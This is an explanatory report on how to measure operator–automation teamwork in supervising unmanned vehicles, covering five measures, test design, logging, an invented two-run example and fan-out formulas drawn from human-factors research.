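# Measuring how well operators and automation work together in controlling unmanned vehicles

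## Operators, automated planners and the five measures

An unmanned vehicle is an air, ground or sea vehicle with no crew aboard. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, note that one unmanned vehicle typically takes several operators (the people who direct or supervise it), often more than a comparable crewed vehicle would. Since at least 2001, military research programmes have tried to reverse that ratio, so that one operator can run several vehicles at once. Their main tool is the automated planner, software that assigns tasks to vehicles and sets their routes or schedules, based on what the operator decides the mission needs.

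In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes at intervals while a computer runs the control loop, the constant sensing and correcting that keeps a vehicle on course. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses Sheridan's earlier list of five operator roles. The operator plans before the automation starts, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome for next time. These roles can recur within one mission. How much the operator has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were.

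The number of vehicles that one person can supervise depends heavily on the software. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which participants could manage up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance declined, and other work that found a lower limit for unmanned aircraft. Operators could handle fewer vehicles when the system required more manual control. A count of vehicles per operator therefore reflects the software at least as much as the person, and is a poor measure of how well the two work together.

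### One mission, step by step

In the simulator that Clare and colleagues used, one operator supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. Together they search an area of land and water for moving targets, track the ones they find and, when orders allow, destroy hostile ones.

The cycle starts when tasks appear. A vehicle's sensor detects a target, and the operator looks at the sensor information, labels the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority. The operator can also create tasks by marking an area of the map to search, sometimes because the command centre has sent a message requesting it.

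The planner then uses a kind of auction to propose which vehicle does each task. Software aboard each vehicle calculates how much each open task would add to the score of that vehicle's plan, and bids that amount. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, the highest bidder gets the task, and the process repeats until no two vehicles hold the same task. In the simulator's original version, the score rose with the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and fell with the time vehicles needed to switch between tasks. When a new plan scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button on the operator's screen turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds.

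When the button flashes, the operator can press it or leave it flashing and attend to something else. Pressing it opens a screen that shows the current schedule, the proposed schedule and a working copy side by side. The operator can then accept the proposal, reject it, or change it by dragging an unassigned task into the working copy to see whether the planner can fit it in and how the rest of the schedule shifts. The simulator does not let operators assign a particular task to a particular vehicle, so an operator who dislikes a search pattern has to create new tasks and let the auction run again.

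Finally, the vehicles travel their routes, return to base for fuel without instruction, and can swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the ground station. However, every weapon launch needs the operator's approval. Meanwhile, targets move and orders change, which creates new tasks, and the cycle begins again.

Disagreements between operator and software are most visible in the operator's choices. Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, studied planning software funded by the US Navy and report that experienced operators sometimes questioned its plans and struggled to understand how it had produced them. They trace these problems to three kinds of goal. The operator enters explicit goals, such as identifying the threats in a region, and the software plans for them. Implicit goals, such as keeping the enemy from noticing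 the search, are known to the operator but not entered. Pre-programmed goals, such as saving fuel, are built into the software, and the operator may never think of them. A plan can score well on the explicit and pre-programmed goals and still look wrong to a competent operator, who also considers the implicit ones. A rejected plan is therefore not enough to show that either the operator or the software performed badly.

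### Why the vehicles' results do not reveal the operator's

*A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* sorts measures by the part of the system they describe. It argues that a single score at the end of the mission is not enough, because the vehicle's performance does not imply a level of performance by the operator, or vice versa. The operator's workload, situation awareness and mental model can all change considerably while the mission score stays the same. Workload is the mental demand that the tasks place on the operator. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening now and what will happen next. A mental model is the operator's understanding of how the system works, which the operator uses to predict its behaviour.

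Clare and colleagues observed this in an experiment in which thirty people each flew two simulated 20-minute missions with one of three interfaces. The first fixed the planner's priorities in advance, the second let the operator pick one of five priorities at a time, and the third allowed any combination of the five. The interfaces made no statistically significant difference to the vehicles' performance, measured by the area searched, the targets found, the time spent tracking them and the hostile targets destroyed.

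The operators' awareness of the situation did differ between interfaces. During the missions they answered questions about the situation through a chat window, and they had to relabel unknown targets when intelligence came in. People who could combine priorities relabelled targets more accurately than people whose priorities were fixed (p = 0.003, where p is the chance of a gap at least that large if the interface made no difference). The evidence for a difference on the chat questions was weaker (p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). A test that recorded only mission results would have missed the difference in awareness.

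In the same experiment, operators found 11% more targets in missions whose orders changed every five minutes than in missions with a single standing order, regardless of the interface they used. The changing orders began with an instruction to cover as much ground as possible in search of new targets, while the standing order was to track and destroy targets as they turned up. This difference in orders may well explain the extra targets, so a higher target count does not necessarily mean that the operators or vehicles performed better.

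Good automation can also hide poor performance by an operator. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Manzey and others in which an automated aid for diagnosing faults was occasionally wrong. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. When the aid was right, someone who accepted its diagnosis without checking it would have got the same result as someone who checked, so their results could differ only when the aid was wrong.

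A low score can also be misleading. In an earlier study by Forest and others, summarised by Clare and colleagues, operators planned missions for several unmanned aircraft and were told to get the most target value in the least time. The interface that gave operators no say over the automated planner's priorities produced the best plans on those two criteria. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had also considered other factors, including how much risk they were prepared to accept. Whether this made them worse planners depends on whether the mission's owner would have wanted them to consider risk. The study had only six participants, so its evidence is limited, but it shows how operators can score lower for considering factors that the score does not measure.

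Measuring the vehicles and the operator separately does not show how well they work together. IDA, a US defence research institute, says that evaluators of any human-machine team must also measure the team as a whole, using measures that are quantitative, objective and relevant to the mission.

### The five measures

The five measures cover what the operator and software achieve together, the plan, the operator, and how control and understanding pass between operator and software.

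- Efficiency is the number of tasks completed per unit of a named resource, such as operator-hours, vehicle-hours or energy. How much does the arrangement get done for what it uses up?
- Plan stability is how little the plan changes from one revision to the next, or over a stated period. Does a plan last long enough for anyone to rely on it?
- Engagement is how far the operator attends to and takes part in the mission. Is the operator involved, or only present?
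- Delegation level is how much of the deciding and acting the operator leaves to automation, which an evaluator can count by decisions or by time, or place on a scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. Who is running the mission?
- Mental-model accuracy is how often, or how closely, the operator's predictions match what the system then does. Does the operator know what is coming?

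*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of how people work with large groups of robots, defines effectiveness as achieving the mission and efficiency as achieving it with the least time or resources. A team that finishes only two tasks, but uses very little time and few resources, may be very efficient and still fail its mission.

Efficiency is the only one of the five measures for which a higher value is clearly better. A plan that never changes is stable but may be out of date. An operator who is busy every minute has no attention left for an emergency. High delegation suits a reliable planner but is dangerous with an unreliable one. Accurate predictions seem desirable, and there is some evidence that they go with better performance. In a study by Stubbs and others, reported by Chen and colleagues, some operators of a simulated robot exploration team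 had a "robot proxy", a software go-between that helped with planning and supervised the less autonomous robots. These operators had more accurate mental models of what the robots could do and explored more efficiently than operators without the proxy. But the proxy also helped with the work itself, so the study does not show that better mental models caused the more efficient exploration.

### Where the measures come from

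The most likely common source for the five would be Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can start an action or change the plan. DARPA's *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA)* (2001), the notice that invited proposals, describes a four-year programme with a budget of about $65 million. The research was to cover how teams are made up and tasked, their tactics, cooperative path planning, uncertainty, and the sharing of initiative between operators and vehicles. Test problems were to start with two to five teams of five to ten elements each and grow to as many as ten teams of 20 to 30. The notice also calls for experiments that "support analysis of human performance and effectiveness", but it does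 not list the quantities to measure.

MICA ended too early for experiments to settle the question. *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams, Open Experimentation Platform* (Corman, Herm and colleagues, 2004), the final report on the simulation platform that Boeing built for the programme, gives MICA's targets as one operator to five vehicles by 2003 and one to 30 by 2005. The programme was cut short when DARPA's priorities changed. Boeing had planned extensive experiments but received only two of the control systems to evaluate, both less capable than the full programme would have made them.

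Even that short trial revealed a problem relevant to plan stability. Both systems replanned the whole mission when their central database changed, but Corman and colleagues found that some of these changes were insignificant or needed only local replanning. Each system also reacted to only some kinds of event, so both failed to replan at times when the mission required it. For example, neither responded when a vehicle's receiver warned of a threat. A count of revisions alone would not have revealed these errors.

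The company Aptima worked on the human side of MICA. In *Human control in mixed-initiative systems*, Linegang, Haimson and colleagues (2003) describe an effort to define the roles of future operators of unmanned combat aircraft, the information they would need and the displays that would provide it. This design work does not set out the five measures. The 2006 study of conflicting goals has the same lead author, but it was part of the Navy's programme and presents a model of why operators and planners disagree.

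The five measures are not a standard, and no publication appears to propose them as a set. Efficiency comes from robotics and operations research, plan stability from research on scheduling, and most of the work on engagement and mental models from human-factors psychology. Delegation level comes from the scales that engineers drew up to describe automation. Nobody has agreed on a single list because, as *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* points out, a complete set of measures depends on the tasks in the particular mission. The same survey remarks that the operator is "almost absent" from a group of measures it reviews, a gap that most of the five address. *Team Metrics*, a more recent paper on several people controlling several unmanned aircraft, argues that new forms of warfare call for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness across people and machines.

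### An invented log of two runs

The following invented log records two runs of the same mission, in which one operator supervises four small battery-powered vehicles for 60 minutes. Twenty-four tasks appear during the hour, each a site that a vehicle must reach and photograph. The planner revises its plan often in run A and seldom in run B.

| Invented log | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
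| Operators | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles | 4 | 4 |
| Tasks that appeared | 24 | 24 |
| Tasks completed | 18 | 15 |
| Energy used by the vehicles | 6 kWh | 4 kWh |
| Plans issued | 40 | 12 |
| Open tasks assigned in each plan | 8 | 8 |
| Time the operator was busy | 42 minutes | 24 minutes |

An open task is one that has appeared but no vehicle has completed. The operator counts as busy while doing something at the controls, such as entering a task, reviewing a plan or answering a message. Clare and colleagues counted busy time in much the same way. Both methods have the weakness that an operator who watches the map closely without touching anything counts as idle.

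Run A completed more tasks but used more energy and more of the operator's time, so the totals do not show which run went better. They also leave out what the operator did with each plan and what the operator expected the vehicles to do next. Evaluators need records of these to measure delegation level and mental-model accuracy.

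## Designing the test and recording the data

Much of the information missing from the totals in the invented log cannot be recovered after the mission. For example, if nobody recorded which plans the operator rejected, they cannot be identified later. Evaluators therefore need to decide what the test is for before the first run, and choose which data to record on that basis.

### The decision and the comparison

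A test should inform a decision that someone has to make, such as which planner to buy, how often a planner should revise its plans, or how many vehicles to give one operator. In civil aviation, a working group sponsored by NASA is trying to find the smallest number of operators who can safely oversee a given number of aircraft without having too much or too little to do. Aptima (2026), the contractor that leads the group's work, says the answer also depends on other air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role.

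The decision the test is meant to inform determines what to record. One of the group's subgroups is developing simulations that can run thousands of times to show how an operation leads to safety problems, and these need figures for how and when operators intervene. A test that supplies those figures has to record the time and cause of every intervention, but one that only compares two planners could record less.

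*Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* (Donmez, Pina and Cummings, 2008) recommends controlled experiments early in development, for example to compare levels of automation, and less controlled evaluation in real operation later. A simulator lets researchers stage emergencies without putting anyone at risk, but it is an artificial setting, so the system also needs field tests.

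Suppose the invented log is meant to help decide how often the planner should revise its plans. Runs A and B, with 40 and 12 plans, are then a suitable comparison. Donmez and colleagues point out that a difference between low and high levels is easier to detect than one between low and medium. However, the two runs provide little information about a planner that issues 25 plans.

Everything else should stay the same, which is hard to arrange. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006), list factors that can bias the results:

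- Communications: delay, variation in the delay, and how much data the link can carry.
- Robot response: the time a vehicle spends computing, and the lag before new information reaches the operator's screen.
- User: training, motivation, stress, time on shift, tactics, the layout of the workspace, the difficulty of the task and even the lighting, as well as the role the person has to play.

Suppose that each new plan in the invented mission freezes the operator's map for two seconds. The map would be frozen for 80 seconds in run A and 24 in run B. If the operator then responded more slowly in run A, the frozen display would be part of the reason. An evaluator can make the delays equal, or at least log them. Practice can also bias the results. If the same person flew run A first, experience alone might explain why run B took less of that person's time. With several operators, half should start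 with each version.

### Participants and scenario

The number of operators limits how small a difference the test can detect. If a measure varies between operators with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of its average over *n* operators is *s*/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many people. This is expensive when the participants are pilots. Donmez and colleagues suggest using more sensitive measures, having each person fly several runs, or recruiting from a narrow group such as experienced pilots. But a narrow group makes the results less general, and extra runs by the same people reveal little about how other operators would perform. Steinfeld and colleagues want participants with a broad range of knowledge and experience when the eventual users will not be robotics experts.

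The scenario also limits how far the results apply. In January 2026, researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology presented a study of people supervising several simulated aircraft at once. According to Aerospace America, operators who saw static mock-ups of a display for ten vehicles worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. A consultant who attended took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. However, the evidence in the magazine's report is operators' comments on the displays, which do not show at what number of vehicles their performance would begin to fall. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, also cautioned that findings from one type of operation may not hold for another. Evaluators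 should therefore test the number of vehicles and type of operation they need to know about, such as eight aircraft making deliveries.

People are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, so it is worth measuring how well operators do it. But the emergencies that would show this are rare, and Donmez and colleagues note that some operators go through a whole career without one. A realistic scenario therefore produces too few emergencies to analyse, but adding many more keeps the operator unusually alert.

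One partial solution is to plant a few events whose right response the evaluator knows in advance. Steinfeld and colleagues propose this for checking whether the operator and robot switch to a suitable level of autonomy. In the invented mission, the evaluator could block a route in a way the planner cannot detect and see whether the operator takes over.

### Choosing a set of measures

Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, sort measures into five classes. They argue that individual measures depend on the mission but the classes apply to any mission, and that a test should include at least one measure from each class. The last column below shows which of this report's five measures is closest to each class. The matches are approximate because the classes were not designed around this report's measures.

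| Class | What it covers | Examples | Nearest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well the mission achieves its goals | Key mission results | Efficiency |
| Automation behaviour efficiency | What the automation does | Reliability, usability, autonomy | Plan stability |
| Human behaviour efficiency | What the operator does | Attention, decision making | Engagement |
| Human behaviour precursors | The operator's state, which influences behaviour | Workload, situation awareness, fatigue | None |
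| Collaborative metrics | How people and machines work together | Trust, mental models, coordination | Delegation level, mental-model accuracy |

None of the five measures covers the operator's state. If engagement drops, the operator may be tired, or may have sensibly decided to leave a reliable planner alone. Evaluators should add a measure of workload or situation awareness to help distinguish these cases. They should also report the share of tasks completed, since efficiency can be high even when the mission fails.

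Pina and colleagues checked their laboratory's past experiments against the classes. The laboratory had regularly measured mission effectiveness, reaction times and decision accuracy, but had neglected attention and collaboration. It had also collected many measures that were correlated and so added little information. They admit they tended to choose popular measures that were easy to collect.

Steinfeld and colleagues group their common metrics differently, by system, operator and robot. The system metrics they propose are effectiveness, efficiency, ratings by the people involved, and how well the team regulates who has the initiative. Measures of initiative include the share of requests for help from each side and how often the robot interrupts the operator for non-critical matters. The operator metrics are situation awareness, workload and the accuracy of mental models. The robot metrics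 are how well it recognises its own limits and faults, how aware it is of people, and how long it can work without attention.

They count a system designed to be fully autonomous as 80% effective if it needs a person to intervene 20% of the time. This definition of effectiveness makes sense for a vehicle that is supposed to drive itself, but it may not suit a planner whose designers expect the operator to correct it, because an intervention may show that the two are working together as intended.

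Pina and colleagues object that the list omits trust, which affects whether and how operators use a robot. They also object that it omits measures of how well people work with each other and how well robots work with each other. These two measures matter less for one operator with one planner than for a larger team.

*Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field and found that researchers use the same name for different quantities. "Neglect tolerance", for example, can mean the time a machine works without a user, the time it sits idle, or the time it takes to catch up. An evaluator should therefore write down how to calculate each measure from the log.

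### Ruling measures in or out

Donmez and colleagues offer five criteria for choosing between candidates:

- Experimental constraints: the time and money it takes to collect and analyse the measure, and whether the test setting allows it.
- Comprehensive understanding: how much the measure explains that the others do not.
- Construct validity: how well it captures what it is supposed to capture.
- Statistical efficiency: whether the test can yield enough observations, and a large enough difference, to detect an effect.
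- Measurement technique efficiency: whether collecting it disturbs the operator or the task.

Operators' own ratings of how well they understand the planner lack construct validity as a measure of their mental models, although they are the easiest measure to collect. Donmez and colleagues make the same objection to self-rated situation awareness, because people who have missed something often do not know that they missed it. They cite a study by Vidulich and Hughes in which about half of the participants based their ratings on how much information they had attended to, and the other half on how much they thought they had overlooked. The same score could therefore mean different things. Evaluators can instead ask operators what a vehicle will do next and check the answer against what it does.

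Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, can increase with either workload or stress, so it cannot be used alone to tell which one changed. The mission score is also a poor measure of workload, since operators with spare capacity can work harder and keep the score steady. Self-rated workload is easy to collect and does not interrupt the mission, but some people report their peak and others their average. Comparing each operator's ratings between runs is therefore safer than comparing ratings between operators.

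Head-mounted eye trackers can be uncomfortable and make the task less realistic. The "freeze" method of measuring situation awareness is more intrusive, because the evaluator stops the simulation at random moments, blanks the screens and asks questions. Donmez and colleagues warn that the interruption can affect performance, workload and anything that depends on timing. Engagement and several of the other measures here depend on timing, so a test that needs them should avoid freezes or reserve them for separate runs.

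Questions that arrive while the mission continues, like those Clare and colleagues sent by chat, are less disruptive but still take up the operator's time. Twelve questions that each take 20 seconds to answer would add four minutes of busy time, a sixth of the 24 minutes in run B. Asking them to measure the operator's mental model would inflate the engagement measure unless the log marks those minutes so that the evaluator can subtract them. For this reason, Donmez and colleagues recommend judging a set of measures together.

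Adding more measures also makes false alarms more likely. With one measure and the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of finding a difference where none exists is 5%. With *k* independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or about 23% for five measures and 64% for 20. Statistical methods that analyse several measures jointly can correct for this, but Donmez and colleagues consider a small, well-chosen set the best protection. It also helps to state, before anyone sees the data, which measure the decision will be based on.

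### Measuring the team as well as its members

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), an IDA briefing for evaluators, distinguishes machines that are tools from those that are teammates. A tool handles inputs and completes assigned functions, whereas a teammate pursues the same goal as the person, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with others. By this definition, an autopilot that flies to a point on the map is a tool, while a planner that reassigns vehicles to pursue the operator's goals is closer to a teammate.

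Wojton and colleagues divide team measures into capability, interaction and performance. Capability covers what the team can do when the test begins, including whether its members have compatible knowledge of the mission. Interaction is how they work together during the test, including how they share attention, pass work to each other and intervene. Performance covers the team's decisions and results, such as whether it finished its tasks in time. They also recommend assessing person and machine in parallel, so an evaluator who examines the operator's attention and judgement should also examine how the software processes information and reaches decisions.

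These team measures require at least two active members. Delegation level is one of them, because it describes how control moves between operator and planner. Mental-model accuracy is harder to classify, because Wojton and colleagues list the mental model among the person's capabilities, while Pina and colleagues treat it as part of collaboration. Either way, the evaluator needs both the operator's prediction and the system's behaviour.

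The briefing presents a framework drawn from earlier research and does not test whether its measures predict how teams perform. For now, its practical use is to check for gaps, such as a log that stores the operator's actions in one file and the planner's in another, with no way to match them.

### What to log

Six kinds of record are enough to calculate all five measures.

| Record | What to store | Main use |
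|---|---|---|
| Plans | Time of issue; what triggered the plan; vehicle, order and expected time for each open task; when the plan took effect, if it did | Plan stability |
| Decisions | Time; what the choice was; who proposed it; who approved, changed or rejected it | Delegation level |
| Operator inputs | Start and end; type of action; vehicle or task concerned; whether it was planned, a response to a problem, or an answer to a test question | Engagement, efficiency |
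| Vehicle states | Position, energy left, current task, control mode and faults, at fixed intervals and at every change | Efficiency, mental-model accuracy |
| Task outcomes | When the task appeared; its priority; which vehicle did it; when it was completed, failed or dropped | Efficiency |
| Prediction questions | Exact wording; time of question and answer; the answer; what the system then did | Mental-model accuracy |

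The decision record needs separate entries for who proposed each plan and who approved it. If the automated planner proposes a plan and the operator clicks "accept" without reading it, a single "decided by" entry would credit the operator with the whole decision. The record should also identify any plan that took effect because nobody objected in time.

Steinfeld and colleagues divide the time an operator takes to respond to a robot's request into four stages: delivering the request, noticing it, understanding and planning, and carrying out the response. The same stages apply to a new plan. The entries below are an invented extract from run A.

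| Time (min:s) | Invented log entry, run A |
|---|---|
| 20:10.0 | Vehicle 2 reports that a headwind is slowing it |
| 20:12.0 | Planner issues a plan that moves task 7 from vehicle 2 to vehicle 3 |
| 20:12.5 | Plan appears on the operator's screen |
| 20:23.5 | Operator opens the plan |
| 20:32.5 | Operator accepts it |
| 20:33.5 | Vehicle 3 turns towards the site of task 7 |

In this extract, delivery took 0.5 seconds, the operator opened the plan 11 seconds later and reviewed it for 9 seconds, and the vehicle responded after another second. The operator took at most 11 seconds to notice the plan, but may have seen it at once and finished something else first. An eye tracker might show when the operator first looked at the plan, but the evaluator would have to weigh that benefit against its intrusiveness. Every device also needs the same clock. If the planner's clock had run one second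 ahead, the plan would have seemed to reach the screen before the planner issued it.

Steinfeld and colleagues also suggest measuring the ratio of operator time to robot time. Five minutes of planning that lets a robot navigate for an hour gives 1:12. In the invented log, four vehicles for 60 minutes make 240 vehicle-minutes, so the ratio is about 1:5.7 in run A (42 busy minutes) and 1:10 in run B (24). These ratios assume that all four vehicles worked for the whole hour, which only the vehicle states can confirm. If a vehicle sat on the ground for 20 minutes, counting that time would make the operator look more productive.

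The evaluator should also store the communication delays, the software version, each operator's training and the order of the runs. Keeping the raw entries as well as the totals lets someone who defines a measure differently recalculate it.

### The NASA and Wisk simulation

In a 2026 simulation, NASA and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no pilot aboard, examined whether one supervisor on the ground can manage three autonomous aircraft (Wisk, 2026). They linked Wisk's laboratory to NASA's simulated control tower at Ames Research Center in California. The aircraft flew set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, among conventional traffic and under existing air traffic control procedures.

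Brinkmann reports in *Aerospace America* that the simulations lasted four days, with controllers from NASA and supervisors from Wisk. Some scenarios were routine, while others included emergencies, such as an aircraft that had to abandon its approach and land elsewhere. At times a supervisor faced more than one emergency at once.

The teams measured how quickly people responded to communications, how long tasks were delayed, situation awareness and workload. They measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale, on which people rate their own workload. Wisk says the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, but its announcement contains no figures for these measures. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026), a trade-press account, doesn't provide them either, and Wisk declined to tell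 Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. NASA's page on its own research into remotely supervised aircraft, *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles Subproject*, also lacks these figures because the agency stopped updating it in February 2026, five months before Wisk announced the simulation.

Without results, outsiders cannot check the claim that one person can safely manage three aircraft. The published accounts also do not mention a comparison, such as the same supervisors handling one aircraft in the same scenarios. That would show how much the two extra aircraft add to workload and delay. Because the supervisors came from Wisk, the results may not apply to people who know the system less well.

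Wisk lists none of the five measures, although the teams may have recorded more than the company announced. Task delay is related to efficiency but does not show how many tasks the supervisor and aircraft completed for the time or energy they used. Workload and situation awareness describe the supervisor's state, a class that none of the five measures covers, and do not show how much the supervisor took part. Wisk does not mention how often the flight plans changed, which decisions the supervisor left to the automation, or whether the supervisor could predict what the aircraft would do. The last two matter most when several emergencies happen at once, because a supervisor attending to one aircraft has to leave the other two to the automation and anticipate what they will do.

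## Measuring efficiency as tasks completed per resource

Efficiency is the number of tasks completed per unit of a resource, and the evaluator's choice of resource can change which run looks better. In the invented log, run A completed 18 tasks and run B completed 15. The table divides each total by each of four resources.

| Tasks completed per unit (invented log) | Run A | Run B | More efficient |
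|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-hour | 18 | 15 | A |
| Hour in which the operator was busy | 25.7 | 37.5 | B |
| Vehicle-hour | 4.5 | 3.75 | A |
| Kilowatt-hour of energy | 3.0 | 3.75 | B |

Both runs used one operator and four vehicles for an hour, so the figures per operator-hour and per vehicle-hour reflect only the task count. Run B does better on the other two measures because it used a third less energy and kept the operator busy for 43% less time.

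The best resource to count is the one in short supply. A company that pays an operator for the whole shift and has no other work for them should count operator-hours. If the operator has other duties, busy time matters more. A team with only a few charged batteries, working far from a power supply, should count energy.

A ratio can be high even when few tasks get done, so it also helps to compare the extra output with the extra resources used. Run A completed three more tasks than run B but used 2 kWh more energy and 18 more busy minutes. Run A is better only if the three extra photographs are worth that much energy and attention.

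### Value, quality and lateness

Simply counting tasks gives each one the same credit. An evaluator can instead multiply each task's value by a quality score and a lateness score, both between 0 and 1, add up the results, and use the total in place of the number of tasks in the ratio.

Suppose 8 of the 24 tasks in the invented log have high priority, and run A completed 4 of them and run B completed 7. If a high-priority task is worth *w* ordinary ones, run A scores 4*w* + 14 and run B scores 7*w* + 8. With *w* = 3 the scores are 26 and 29, so run B is now ahead per operator-hour too. The runs tie at *w* = 2.

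Now suppose an unusable photograph earns nothing and a late one earns half. Run A had two unusable and four late photographs, all of ordinary sites. Run B had one unusable photograph of an ordinary site and two late ones of high-priority sites. With *w* = 3 the scores fall to 22 and 25, and the runs now tie at *w* = 1.5. Since the choice of weights can change which run scores higher, the evaluator should fix them before seeing the data and report the plain count as well. The evaluator should also measure lateness from when a task appeared. If lateness were measured from assignment, a planner could leave tasks unassigned for half an hour and still get full credit.

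A score can easily leave out useful work. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo ran a simulated bomb-disposal exercise in which participants earned points for disarming bombs and mines and lost points for destroyed robots, wrongly marked bombs and every second that passed. Participants also had to answer a commander's questions, but their answers did not affect the score. The researchers later thought that perhaps they should have.

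### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Giving an operator more vehicles can increase the number of tasks completed per operator-hour. Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can control effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a vehicle can be left alone before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to the vehicle to restore or maintain its performance.

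Their example is a simple robot that drives in the direction the operator gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it drives before stopping. Its interaction time is how long the operator takes to look at the situation, choose a new direction and enter it.

One cycle of driving and instruction lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the operator's time. The robot therefore needs a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's attention, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's time:

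FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a hypothetical vehicle has a neglect time of 6 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes. Its cycle lasts 8 minutes and it needs a quarter of the operator's time, so fan-out is 6/2 + 1 = 4. The operator attends to vehicle 1 from minute 0 to minute 2, then to vehicles 2, 3 and 4 for two minutes each, and returns to vehicle 1 at minute 8, just as it needs help again. The operator has no idle time, so utilization (the share of mission time spent busy with tasks) is 100%.

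Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure neglect time. An evaluator can give the vehicle a random goal and time how long it makes acceptable progress alone, or watch real use and time how long after each instruction the operator gives another or progress falls below the acceptable level. The second method often gives shorter times because operators step in early when they see a dead end ahead or do not trust the vehicle. Interaction time is harder to measure because a log of clicks does not show when the operator is thinking about a vehicle.

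Evaluators can also measure fan-out directly. One method is to keep adding vehicles until performance levels off, which is realistic but takes many trials. A quicker method is to give the operator more vehicles than anyone could manage and count, at regular intervals, how many are working above the threshold.

In the invented log, dividing vehicle time by operator time gives a rough fan-out of 5.7 for run A and 10 for run B. These figures are right only if every vehicle stayed above the threshold and the operator spent all the busy time attending to vehicles. The operator may have been less busy in run B because the vehicles needed less help, or because they sat idle without the help they needed.

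Fan-out can rise without any increase in the work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the example vehicle's neglect time would be 12 minutes and fan-out would rise from 4 to 7. But the operator would still give one instruction every two minutes, and each instruction would move a vehicle the same distance. Seven slow vehicles would therefore cover as much ground as four fast ones, so output per operator-hour would stay the same and output per vehicle-hour would fall.

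### Adding waiting time

The basic formula leaves out the time that a vehicle spends waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two kinds of wait. A vehicle may queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. With WT as the waiting time, their formula is:

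FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A one-minute wait lowers the estimate for the invented vehicle from 4 to 6/(2 + 1) + 1 = 3. All three times must be measured on the same basis, such as the average per interaction. Combining an average neglect time with an hour's total waiting time would make the estimate far too low.

The formula treats each minute a vehicle waits as if the operator had spent it on that vehicle. This makes sense when the operator was idle and had not noticed the problem, because that minute was lost. It is harder to justify when the vehicle was waiting for the operator to finish with another one, because the formula has already counted that minute as the other vehicle's interaction time. Where queues cause most of the waiting, the estimate may be too low.

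In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, queues were the smaller problem. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four identical simulated aircraft attacking targets on a schedule. There were four versions of the software, with three people using each:

- A table of times and targets.
- The same information drawn as a timeline.
- A timeline that also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes.
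- A timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Each operator flew two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The average wait was 35 seconds for queues and 264 seconds for problems that operators had not noticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These percentages also count the time that vehicles waited while the operator worked on the vehicles' problems, which the formula includes in interaction time.

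Adding the waits to the formula lowered the capacity estimates for the harder session by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with the other versions. People whose software suggested schedule changes did badly in that session because they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked vehicles in trouble.

The percentages are uncertain. Each version had three participants, so one unusually slow person could change a result considerably. The researchers recorded a problem as unnoticed when a vehicle needed help and the operator was not using the controls, so an operator who was silently working out what to do would have counted as unaware. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which shortens the time a vehicle can fly alone but does not make people think faster, so real operators might manage more aircraft than the experiment suggests.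 Cummings and Mitchell say that the formula gives an upper limit on the number of vehicles a person can control, not an exact prediction.

### Averages and queues

In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) list the assumptions behind the basic formula: vehicles request help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and the operator always attends to the correct vehicle.

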